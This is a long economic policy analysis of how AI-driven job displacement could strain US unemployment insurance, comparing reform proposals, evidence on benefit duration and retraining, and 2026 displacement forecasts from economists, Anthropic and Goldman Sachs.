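Governments have a mixed record of adapting when they have decades to do so. American towns and states made secondary school normal for teenagers in roughly the same decades that factories electrified, so large institutions can change over a generation. But the United States set up unemployment insurance only during the Depression, after industrial workers had been losing jobs in slumps for decades. Since 1970, Congress has also relied more on temporary expansions during recessions than on fixing the weak triggers that start Extended Benefits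 payments.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give air traffic control as an example of an institution that failed to modernise. It still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Writing about AI misuse rather than jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan also blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for its reluctance to invest in resilience. Benefit offices face many of the same obstacles as the insurer with the thirty-year-old database, including old software, legal duties to explain decisions and staff who need training. Unlike the insurer, they have no competitors pushing them to change sooner.

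## Two views on which speed is not the main problem

Amodei and his critics disagree about how fast AI will displace workers, but they agree that the speed matters a great deal. Two other groups think it is the wrong thing to worry about. Labour advocates and economists on the left argue that the American safety net already fails people when unemployment is low, so governments should repair it whatever AI does. Conservative critics argue that bigger programmes keep people out of work however fast AI spreads.

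### Repairing the safety net whatever AI does

*In the age of AI, new report explains* (2024), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, called mass joblessness from AI "highly unlikely". The institute saw no compelling evidence that AI affects jobs very differently from earlier technologies. Introducing a webinar in May 2026, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) blamed inequality and unemployment on "excess employer power" and warned that panic about AI diverts attention from that power. On this reasoning, a call-centre worker who loses her job needs an income while she looks for another and an economy in which employers have to compete for staff, whether her employer replaced her with a chatbot or moved the work to Manila.

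In the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, Mary Beech lists reforms to prepare unemployment insurance for "any scenario". She wants higher benefits that last longer, wider and more uniform eligibility, and different incentives for employers, who can now hold down their payroll tax by disputing former workers' claims. Senate Democrats included similar reforms in a bill that month, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

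The repairs would help even if AI displaced nobody. According to Equitable Growth, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost three quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. Many states have also cut how much they pay and for how long since the Great Recession of 2007–2009, according to NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*. (NELP is the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.)

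Michele Evermore of NELP argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) that policymakers do not need to know the scale or pace of AI displacement before acting. She points out that bipartisan commissions recommended reforms to unemployment insurance in 1980 and 1996, and Congress has yet to enact them. When the pandemic began, it was too late for reform, so Congress added three temporary programmes to a system that was already failing.

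One of the temporary programmes covered people whom ordinary unemployment insurance left out, if they were out of work because of COVID-19. Several states asked for the reason only on the first claim. That autumn the Labor Department told these states that they needed a reason for every week, so they had to go back and ask everyone who had received the money that year. Anyone who did not reply counted as overpaid, including people who had never received the question. Evermore thinks the temporary programmes saved lives and livelihoods, but she expects the same confusion whenever Congress builds on a broken system in a hurry.

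The argument works best for repairs that take years and would be useful in any recession, such as replacing old claims software. It helps less in deciding how big the system should be. A state can justify a trust fund large enough for an ordinary recession without any forecast about AI, but whether to hold five times as much depends on how many people might lose their jobs at once. The argument also does not fully avoid the question of speed, since the 1980 recommendations have waited 46 years and Evermore herself warns that there is little time to act before a crisis.

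### General insurance or a programme for AI

In *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, published in The Argument, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale argues against creating a separate programme for people displaced by AI. She does not want "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", a reference to the US programme created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Nobody knows whom AI will displace, she writes, and if Congress had believed Hinton's warning and subsidised retraining for radiologists, it would have spent the money on a profession that kept growing. Researchers now worry about young workers in exposed occupations, but Gimbel suspects that something other than AI may be responsible for the fall in their employment, because it began immediately after ChatGPT came out, before firms knew how to use it.

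A separate programme also has to establish why each applicant lost her job. Suppose an insurer hands half its claims work to AI in a year when it also loses customers, then lays off 40 adjusters. Nobody can say which of the 40 lost their jobs to AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same difficulty with imports. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, notes that workers and their representatives filed 26 petitions in the programme's first six years and officials approved none, partly because the legal test was so strict. He also thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI far more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. He would still add some targeted help to a general programme, because displacement by trade seems to have done more damage than other job losses.

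General unemployment insurance pays for a job search, which may not be enough for someone whose occupation has disappeared. Gimbel cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on American telephone operators, which found that automation hurt the women who were operators at the time but not later generations, who went into other work.

### Gramm and Solon's case against larger programmes

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator who chaired the Banking Committee, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argue the opposite in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in February 2026. Gramm and Solon (2026) start from creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new technology makes old jobs and investments unprofitable. They see the lost jobs as part of the gain because they free people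 to produce something more valuable. In their view, society benefits more the sooner workers move, so a programme that delays them wastes some of AI's benefits.

They credit American prosperity partly to this mobility. They write that three times as many Americans as EU workers changed jobs in 2025, and that since 2000 about 5.1 million Americans a month have left or lost a job, compared with more than 5.2 million new jobs. The monthly figures make changing jobs look easier than it is for displaced workers, because they include people who quit, often with another job lined up.

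Gramm and Solon then turn to past programmes. More than five million people have received Trade Adjustment Assistance, but in the studies Gramm and Solon cite, it did not raise earnings, and participants went back to work more slowly than non-participants. They also cite a 1988 study by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, which found that each extra week of unemployment benefits kept a worker unemployed for up to one extra day. Finally, they write that since President Lyndon Johnson began expanding federal aid in the 1960s under the War on Poverty, federal welfare spending has passed $70,000 a year per poor family, while labour force participation among able-bodied people in the poorest fifth has fallen from 68 percent in 1967 to 36 percent.

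They accept that benefits cushion displaced workers and that these workers value them, but fear that a large expansion of benefits could "idle tens of millions of workers". They propose combining a work requirement with a national AI employment system that would assess people's aptitudes, train them individually and match them to openings in real time.

Part of this resembles Evermore's plan. She thinks unemployed people need less retraining and more help in seeing where their existing skills fit. She would restore the Employment Service, the public job-placement agency founded in 1933, so that the day after a layoff, a worker could talk to an adviser who knows which industries are growing. Gramm and Solon would give that work to software. They and Evermore disagree mainly about how much income people should receive while looking for work, and for how long.

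The War on Poverty is their weakest example. A family is often in the poorest fifth because nobody in it has a job, and changes since 1967 in the kinds of families that are poor would change the participation figure even if benefits had no effect. The example is also of little use for judging unemployment insurance, which is temporary and tied to recent work.

### Do longer benefits delay the return to work?

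Their point about unemployment insurance has better support. If each extra week of benefits lengthens unemployment by a day, doubling the maximum from 26 to 52 weeks would keep the average recipient unemployed for up to 26 more days. That is a real drawback, but it is far from permanent unemployment.

Congress provided a much larger test in the Great Recession, when it extended benefits to as much as 99 weeks. Robert Valletta of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that ten extra weeks of benefits lengthened unemployment by about a week and a half, close to Katz and Meyer's result. But unemployment ends when people either find a job or stop looking for one. Henry Farber, Jesse Rothstein and Valletta separated these outcomes using a household survey that interviewed the same people in successive months between 2008 and 2014. They found that extended benefits had little or no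 effect on how fast people found jobs, and lengthened unemployment mainly because fewer people stopped looking.

Suppose that each month 10 percent of a group of unemployed people find work and another 10 percent give up looking. The average spell of unemployment lasts five months, and half the group eventually find work. If benefits halve the share who give up each month and change nothing else, the average spell lengthens to almost seven months, although nobody has taken longer to accept a job. Two thirds of the group now find work.

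Gramm and Solon quote the Congressional Budget Office's finding that many workers find jobs just before or after their benefits run out. Equitable Growth cites research on the same recession and the one in 2001, which found that many recipients were still unemployed when their extended benefits ended, and that their household income then fell sharply. Both findings can be true, because a deadline leads people who were holding out for a better job to accept an offer sooner but does little to help people who can't get hired.

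Stronger evidence for Gramm and Solon comes from Missouri, which cut the maximum duration of unemployment benefits by 16 weeks for new claimants in April 2011. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas compared people who claimed just before and just after the change. Each week of lost benefits shortened unemployment by about a quarter of a week. The state's unemployment rate also fell by about as much as it would have if the people who found work sooner had taken no jobs from others. Unemployment was high at the time, so incentives apparently mattered even in a slump.

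Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman found a larger effect nationally. They estimated that Congress's failure to renew the extensions in December 2013 led around two million more people to find work the following year. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis found a much smaller effect by studying states that got longer benefits only because of errors in early unemployment figures. They estimated that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

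Longer benefits therefore probably delay some people's return to work by days or weeks. Even the two million is far below tens of millions. But Gramm and Solon were also writing about a guaranteed minimum income, and no benefit extension is a test of that.

### Where robots replaced workers

Those studies concern recessions, after which many employers hire again. Brollo's IMF working paper examines automation. Brollo estimated how far industrial robots spread between 2000 and 2007 in each US commuting zone, an area within which most residents also work. Firms may buy robots because their business is already changing, so she used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of the technology. She then asked whether robots did less harm in states with generous unemployment insurance. In simplified form, her equation is:

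change in wages = *β* × robots + *δ* × generous + *α* × (robots × generous) + other factors

"Robots" is the increase in robots per thousand workers, which was about one over the period. "Generous" is 1 in states where the maximum weekly benefit multiplied by the maximum number of weeks was above the median in 2000, and 0 elsewhere. Each additional robot per thousand workers therefore changes wages by *β* in the less generous states and by *β* + *α* in the generous ones. Brollo ran the same test for employment, and a similar one for poverty using cash assistance to poor families.

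| Outcome | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Where support was more generous |
|---|---|---|
| Employment as a share of population | Down 0.6 percentage points | No difference with generous unemployment insurance |
| Average hourly wages | Down 0.8 percent | Fall about two thirds smaller with generous unemployment insurance |
| Poverty rate | Up 0.3 percentage points | Rise offset by generous cash assistance, but not by unemployment insurance |

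Employment did not fall further in the states with generous benefits, as it should have if the benefits had discouraged people from working for years. The benefits did not save jobs either, but they did protect wages, mainly for workers without a college degree. Brollo attributes this to people having time to find jobs that suited them, but she inferred this from pay and did not observe how well people matched their jobs. Equitable Growth reports a result consistent with this from North Carolina, where wages and the quality of job matches declined after the state cut benefits in 2013.

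States with generous insurance may differ in other ways. Brollo replies that any such difference would have to protect wages without affecting employment, but strong unions or a higher minimum wage might do that. Most states also paid for about 26 weeks, so the comparison mainly tests larger weekly payments rather than the longer benefits that Gramm and Solon criticise. The shock was also slow. Employment fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so it is unclear whether the same insurance would protect wages if AI displaced millions of office workers within two years.

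### What Trade Adjustment Assistance did for participants

The best-known evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Mathematica carried out for the Labor Department in 2012, supports Gramm and Solon. Leibenluft recounts that after four years, participants had almost caught up with comparable unemployed workers but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. It acknowledged that four years may be too short, that the study period included the Great Recession, and that participants may have differed from other workers in ways it could not measure.

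The economist Benjamin Hyman later got around the last problem. Some officials approved far more petitions than others, so whether workers got help depended partly on who happened to handle their case. Using this variation and 20 years of census data, Hyman found that participants gave up about $10,000 in income while training and earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short.

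Hyman also studied the programme's wage insurance with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive. The insurance paid workers over 50 part of the difference if their new job paid less than their old one. The researchers compared people just above and below the age limit and found that the insurance raised the chance of employment by 8 to 17 percent for two years and returned more revenue to the government than it cost. Wage insurance largely avoids Gramm and Solon's objection because it pays only people who take a job.

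### What each view concedes about a very fast shock

Supporters of repair disagree about how much it could achieve in a fast shock. Equitable Growth concedes that even a reformed unemployment insurance system would fall short if AI caused broad structural job losses. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) nevertheless rejects uncertainty about the pace as an excuse for waiting. Gimbel is more confident, and calls unemployment insurance the first backstop whatever the scale of the disruption. One reader of The Argument objected that benefits last about half a year and require regular job applications, which is no use if AI has taken all the jobs. The reader added that removing the time limit, the applications and the need for a work record would turn unemployment insurance into a universal basic income.

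Gramm and Solon concede less, because they assume there will be new jobs for displaced workers. Better matching fills vacancies faster, but it cannot place 5 million people in 3 million openings. In that case, a work requirement would cut off benefits to people who had done nothing wrong.

A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, where Gramm is a visiting scholar, does allow for significant job loss from AI. It proposes merging 70 smaller safety-net programmes, worth over $115 billion a year, into a capped grant that states could quickly redirect to displaced workers. The cap limits the federal debt, but each person would get less as displacement grows. If AI displaced 17 million people in a year and states diverted the whole $115 billion from its present uses, each would get less than $7,000.

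## How many workers forecasts expect AI to displace, and how soon

The size a programme needs to be depends on how many people AI displaces each year, but most public predictions give only a total or an unemployment rate. Three 2026 studies are detailed enough to convert into annual rates: a survey of economists, a set of scenarios from Anthropic, and an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. They measure different things, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly.

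### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues, whose survey supplied many of the arguments for slow adoption, also asked respondents for numerical forecasts. Besides the 69 economists, they surveyed 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

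Respondents read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They then forecast the economy in each scenario, bearing in mind that employers might not yet be using all of AI's abilities.

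| Economists' median forecast | Slow progress | Overall forecast | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.5% | 61.0% | About 59% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects less unemployment in 2030 than the United States had in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when the rate passed 7 percent. Labor force participation would change more. It has not been below 60 percent for a full year since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Unemployment insurance requires a job search, so many of the workers in this forecast would get no help from it.

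The economists were much less sure about 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, they typically gave an 80 percent chance that labour force participation would be between 45.5 and 61 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' answers and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent. At that level, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

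AI would cause only part of the fall to 55 percent, because participation would decline anyway as the population ages. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's share by comparing scenarios. Participation falls 7 points from its early 2026 level if AI progress is rapid and 2.8 points if it is slow. The 4.2-point difference is about 60 percent of the decline in the rapid scenario, or 11 million people in today's adult population. Karger and colleagues round these figures down to "roughly half" and 10 million, and warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

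The economists expect the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios to reach 2.2 points by 2030, so more than half of the effect in 2050 would arrive within the first four years. Losses that early would be a problem for institutions that need several years to expand.

The researchers invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the responses to correct for this. The survey closed in February 2026, nine months before an AI agent completed 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the same economists might now give rapid progress a more than 14 percent chance.

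### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a model rather than a survey of opinions. Two of its authors, Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, were mentioned above. The model separates cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers, from all others, which range from nursing assistants to electricians. It leaves out advances in robotics, so AI affects only cognitive work.

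Each scenario starts from five assumptions about AI, which fill the first five rows of the table. The other rows are results.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI does the task alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
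| New tasks for people per 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among workers from cognitive occupations | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it is involved in 12 percent of all work. It does three quarters of that alone, which takes 9 percent of all work away from people. New tasks replace a quarter of the lost work, leaving a net loss of just under 7 percent. The same calculation gives a net loss of 1 percent in the modest scenario and 27 percent in the extreme one.

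Employment falls by less than the amount of work AI takes over, because customers buy more as output gets cheaper, and firms then need more of the work that people still do. Some of the growth also creates jobs in other occupations, which hire some of the displaced workers.

How much unemployment follows depends on how easily workers can change occupations. In the model, a cognitive worker seeking a job outside cognitive work is normally an estimated 17 percent as likely to find one as a job seeker who already comes from those occupations. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be trying to make the same move at once. Employers in growing occupations also need time to recruit. Each month they advertise only part of the extra jobs they want to fill, from a tenth in the modest scenario to half in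 the extreme one. The economists acknowledge that nobody can estimate these figures precisely before AI has displaced many workers.

Forecast job losses also depend on how quickly wages fall, because employers would keep more people on if they could cut pay immediately. Korinek and colleagues' main results assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay at which everyone would have work closes in a year. When they reran the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, unemployment among cognitive workers was 2.6 percent, but their pay was 42 percent lower than without AI. With very rigid wages, unemployment reached 24 percent. Unemployment insurance would do little in the flexible case, since it does not compensate people who keep their jobs on much lower pay.

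Of the three scenarios, only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say that current data can't rule any of them out. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about the same assumptions, and the median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, estimates that about 10 percent of the public holds views that match the extreme scenario.

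All three scenarios begin from the same estimates for mid-2026 and differ little before 2028. In the paper's extreme scenario, AI's share of the economy's work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 7.5 percent at the start of 2028 and 30 percent two years later. Officials could therefore watch the labour market until the end of 2027 without learning much about which scenario they were in.

The model omits recessions and policy responses. It also assumes that unemployed people do not cut their spending, so job losses in one industry cannot spread to shops and restaurants. These omissions could make the results too mild or too severe. The model also assumes that AI does not change the size of the labour force, so displaced workers all keep looking for work. In reality some would give up, and measured unemployment would be lower than 11.9 percent without anyone being better off.

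Economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about the scenarios. According to Anthropic, some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme case as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data.

### Goldman Sachs' estimate

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, wrote in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers while firms adopt it. He also expects slower hiring, which would not count as displacement, to reduce employment by another 3 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

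Briggs said on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June that he assumes AI will raise productivity by 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it. He then estimates job losses from the historical relationship between productivity gains from new technology and the number of workers displaced. His figures imply that each 1 percent gain displaces about 0.6 percent of workers. He estimates that AI will displace 15 million people over ten years, and he expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any single year.

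In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong forecast that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. The estimate has since risen to 9 percent, though the assumed productivity gain is still 15 percent. Briggs and Dong also estimated that AI could automate a quarter of all work hours, according to Fortune (2026). The 9 percent forecast therefore does not require AI to replace everyone whose work it could do.

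Briggs does not expect the losses to be permanent. American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, and he says that creating jobs 5 percent faster would be enough to absorb everyone AI displaces. The arithmetic works, since 5 percent of 30 million is 1.5 million a year, or 15 million in a decade. But other research by the bank, which Fortune (2026) describes, found that workers displaced by technology tend to move into more routine jobs that use fewer of their analytical and social skills. Briggs's calculation counts these workers as absorbed even if their new jobs suit them poorly, as when a laid-off financial analyst becomes a receptionist.

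### Why automation layoffs cluster in recessions

Briggs's October research suggests that displacement is unlikely to be spread evenly over ten years. He found in several decades of data that firms replaced few workers with technology while the economy was growing, and many more when it slowed. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, stayed roughly level during expansions. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level.

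He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years. Comparing industries, he found that a productivity gain from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when the national rate was already rising.

The usual explanation is that firms put off unpleasant reorganisations until they have to cut costs. A profitable insurer may buy software that can do most of its data entry and still keep its clerks, because dismissing them would mean paying severance and upsetting the remaining staff. When sales fall, it has to reduce its payroll, and the clerks are the easiest employees to do without. When customers return, it doesn't need to rehire the clerks.

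Some of the pattern would exist without automation, since recessions hit factories hard and many factory jobs are routine. The jobs did not come back, which is better evidence that technology had a role. AI may not follow the same pattern, because firms can subscribe to AI software without a large investment and may have less reason to wait.

If AI displacement is concentrated in recessions, workers will need help when safety institutions are already busy. Suppose that AI displaces Goldman's 15 million people over ten years, and that two thirds of them lose their jobs during a two-year recession. AI would then displace 5 million people a year during the recession and about 600,000 a year the rest of the time. Benefit offices would receive those claims on top of the recession's ordinary ones, while state trust funds were already paying out more than usual. Employers would also be hiring less,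 so displaced workers would have more trouble finding new jobs.

Governments are used to extending unemployment benefits in a recession, which would help workers displaced by AI. But the extra weeks end when the economy recovers, and a recovery does not bring back jobs that firms have automated. Officials might also mistake AI layoffs for ordinary recession layoffs and expect the jobs to return.

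The finding also weakens Briggs's assurance in June that unemployment would rise by less than a percentage point in any year, which he said depended on job losses being spread out enough. By October he was warning that a slowdown would probably speed up automation and deepen the downturn.

### The forecasts as annual rates

Annual rates calculated from the forecasts must distinguish gross displacement from the net change in employment. Every displaced worker may need benefits for a time, but only the net loss in employment adds to the lasting backlog.

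Karger and colleagues asked about net changes. In the rapid scenario, about 59.3 percent of adults are in the labour force in 2030 and 94 percent of those have jobs, so 55.7 percent of adults are working. The slow scenario gives 58.4 percent. The gap of 2.7 points, applied to 270 million adults, is a little over 7 million people, or about 1.8 million a year for four years. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

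In the forecast by Korinek and colleagues, the closest figure to gross displacement is a 21.5 percent fall in cognitive employment. About 102 million Americans now work in cognitive occupations, so this would be a loss of about 22 million jobs, or 6.3 million a year over three and a half years. The net figure comes from the rise in unemployment above its normal 3.8 percent. Goldman's 15 million is already a gross figure, and dividing it by ten gives 1.5 million a year.

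| Forecast | Period | Displaced workers per year | Extra people without work, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' survey, rapid progress | 2026–2029 | Not asked | 1.8 million |
| Economists' survey, rapid progress | 2030–2049 | Not asked | 250,000 |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | Mid-2026 to 2029 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | Mid-2026 to 2029 | 1.1 million | 400,000 |
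| Anthropic's extreme scenario | Mid-2026 to 2029 | 6.3 million | 4.0 million |
| Goldman Sachs estimate | Ten years | 1.5 million | None in the long run |

American employers already displace about 2.5 million people a year. Under Goldman's estimate, AI would raise that number by 60 percent, to about 2.3 percent of the labour force. Under the extreme scenario, AI would multiply it by three and a half. That multiple is an average, and most of AI's expansion in the scenario comes in 2028 and 2029. If job losses followed the same curve as AI's share of work, they would run at nearly 9 million a year in those two years.

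None of these figures is a forecast of layoffs. In the Anthropic model, firms that need fewer people first stop replacing those who leave, and dismiss workers only if that doesn't reduce staff enough. People who leave jobs in a shrinking occupation for ordinary reasons then find fewer openings, so they can be unemployed for long periods even when there are few dismissals.

AI's current effect on jobs is much smaller than most of the rates in the table. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026) estimated that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, or about 190,000 over the full year, after counting jobs that AI had helped to create.

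Confusing displacement with net job losses can make one person's forecasts look contradictory. Acemoglu told a reporter that 10 percent displacement within a decade was likely, and said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that net job losses over the next five years would be "less than two to four percent". Both forecasts can be right if most displaced workers find other jobs.

### Why the forecasts differ

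The forecasts make different assumptions about what AI can do, how quickly employers use it, and what happens to the workers it displaces. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's work. In its extreme scenario, AI is more capable and more widely used, and does 30 percent, two and a half times as much. The amount of work people lose rises fourfold because the extreme scenario also assumes more automation and no new tasks. Workers also move between occupations more slowly in that scenario, which adds to unemployment.

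Goldman's forecast averages 1.5 million displaced workers a year, not far from the 1.1 million in the substantial scenario. The two sources differ more about work in the long run. Briggs expects new jobs to appear as they have after earlier technologies, whereas the extreme scenario assumes no new cognitive tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated work over the following thirty years. Their modest scenario continues the more recent trend.

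AI in the surveyed economists' rapid scenario is more capable than in Anthropic's extreme one, because it includes robots that can do most physical work. Yet the median economist expects 6 percent unemployment in 2030, about half of Anthropic's figure. This is partly because the economists expect many people to leave the labour force, which Anthropic's model does not allow. But the net loss of work is also smaller in the survey, at about 7 million people compared with 14 million in Anthropic's model. The economists must therefore expect employers to adopt AI more slowly, or displaced workers to find jobs more easily.

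Karger and colleagues also found that most of the surveyed experts' disagreement in long-run forecasts remained when they imagined the same AI, because they expected it to have different effects on the economy. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, one of the economists behind the July 2026 statement, who had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different progress in AI. Good evidence on how long the first displaced workers take to find new jobs would therefore settle more of the dispute than a new model that doubles the best score on a benchmark.

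## Why speed matters when retraining capacity is limited

How long a displaced worker takes to find a new job depends partly on how many other people are looking at the same time. Training courses have limited places, career advisers can see only so many clients a week, and growing firms can take on only so many new staff. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), by the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, builds a model around these limits, keeping the eventual amount of automation fixed and varying only how quickly it arrives. Some other models of AI and the economy leave the limits out. In *GATE* (2025), for instance, displaced workers move to other tasks either instantly or not at all, so no queue forms.

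### From adoption speed to displacement

Adoption in Levy Yeyati's model follows the same S-curve as in the earlier calculation of how much notice institutions would get. If *a* is the share of the eventual automation that employers have already carried out, then

yearly increase in *a* = *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

where *κ* (kappa) is the speed of adoption. If AI eventually automates a share *i* of all work, the displacement flow is *i* times this increase. Since *a* × (1 − *a*) is largest when *a* is one half, where it equals one quarter, the flow peaks at *i* × *κ* ÷ 4.

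Levy Yeyati sets *i* at 35 percent and assumes that employers have already carried out a tenth of that automation. The table applies his two main speeds to today's US labour force.

| | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption speed *κ* | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Time from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Time until displacement peaks | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
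| Displacement at the peak, share of the workforce | 2.6% a year | 8.75% a year |
| Displacement at the peak, people | 4.5 million a year | 15 million a year |
| Total still to be displaced | 54 million | 54 million |

At its peak, the fast transition displaces as many people in a year as Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace in ten years. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario implies no more than about 9 million people displaced a year.

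### How a queue slows everyone in it

The number of displaced workers who get back into work each year is

*M* = *Z*(1 − exp(−*ρU*/*Z*))

Here *U* is the number of people still trying, *Z* is yearly adjustment capacity, and *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which people succeed when there is no queue. Levy Yeyati estimates *ρ* from the records of a federal training programme. Displaced workers in the programme finished their courses and had jobs some months later at a rate of 1.26 a year, which means an average wait of 1 ÷ 1.26, or about 0.8 years.

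When few people are waiting, *M* is close to *ρU*, so twice as many job seekers means twice as many placements. As the queue grows, *M* approaches *Z* and almost stops rising. The average wait is the queue divided by yearly placements, *U*/*M*. The table shows this wait for a capacity of 4.5 million a year, assuming for simplicity that the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up.

| Length of the queue | People waiting | Placements per year | Average wait |
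|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | Very few | Very few | 0.8 years |
| One year's capacity | 4.5 million | 3.2 million | 1.4 years |
| Two years' capacity | 9.0 million | 4.1 million | 2.2 years |
| Three years' capacity | 13.4 million | 4.4 million | 3.1 years |

When the queue triples from 4.5 to 13.4 million people, placements rise by only about a third, so the wait more than doubles.

### When workers stop waiting

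From time to time, each displaced worker in the model gets a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring early. She takes it if it is worth more to her than staying in the queue. A long queue makes staying less attractive because it delays the new job and its pay.

Wages also fall in the jobs people retrain for. In the model, everyone who retrains enters the part of the economy that AI is not automating, and the extra workers push down wages there. On Levy Yeyati's assumptions, those wages end up about 22 percent lower in the slow transition and about 18 percent lower in the fast one. In the fast transition they fall sooner but by less, because fewer people get through retraining to compete for the work. Final wages alone would therefore make the fast transition look better.

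If retraining capacity is 4.5 million workers a year, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good in the slow transition and 26.0 percent in the fast one. With 54 million people displaced, that is about 4 million people in the slow transition and 14 million in the fast one. If capacity is half as large, the shares rise to 24.4 and 45.3 percent.

The 8 percent is an input, because Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to make the slow transition match the January 2024 round of the official survey of displaced workers. In that survey, about 8 percent had worked again or claimed unemployment insurance but had since left the labour force, perhaps only temporarily. He therefore assumes that a transition displacing 4.5 million people a year at its peak would push no larger a share of them out of the labour force than a calm labour market did.

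### How much productivity would justify the faster path

A fast transition also brings AI's productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that, if only market output counts, the total gain in labour productivity would have to be 12.0 percent for this benefit to cover the extra costs of speed. Additional exits account for about two thirds of that figure, and the rest comes from the extra time people spend out of work before they find a job or give up.

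The required gain falls to 7.2 percent if the calculation also counts the value of free time. Using an experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais, he values time away from work at 58 percent of the pay people give up. When someone who would have earned $50,000 a year leaves the labour force, output falls by $50,000 a year but welfare falls by only $21,000. He does not count time in the queue as free time, because people there are busy training and applying for jobs.

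It is uncertain whether AI will deliver that much. He compares the thresholds with a gain of 1.4 percent, based on the time workers say AI saves them, and with the OECD's low and high estimates of 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the 9.4 percent gain would justify the faster path on welfare, and none of the three would justify it on output. The 15 percent gain that Goldman Sachs assumes would be enough on both measures, but Goldman expects AI to displace 9 percent of workers rather than 35 percent, so the costs would also be much smaller.

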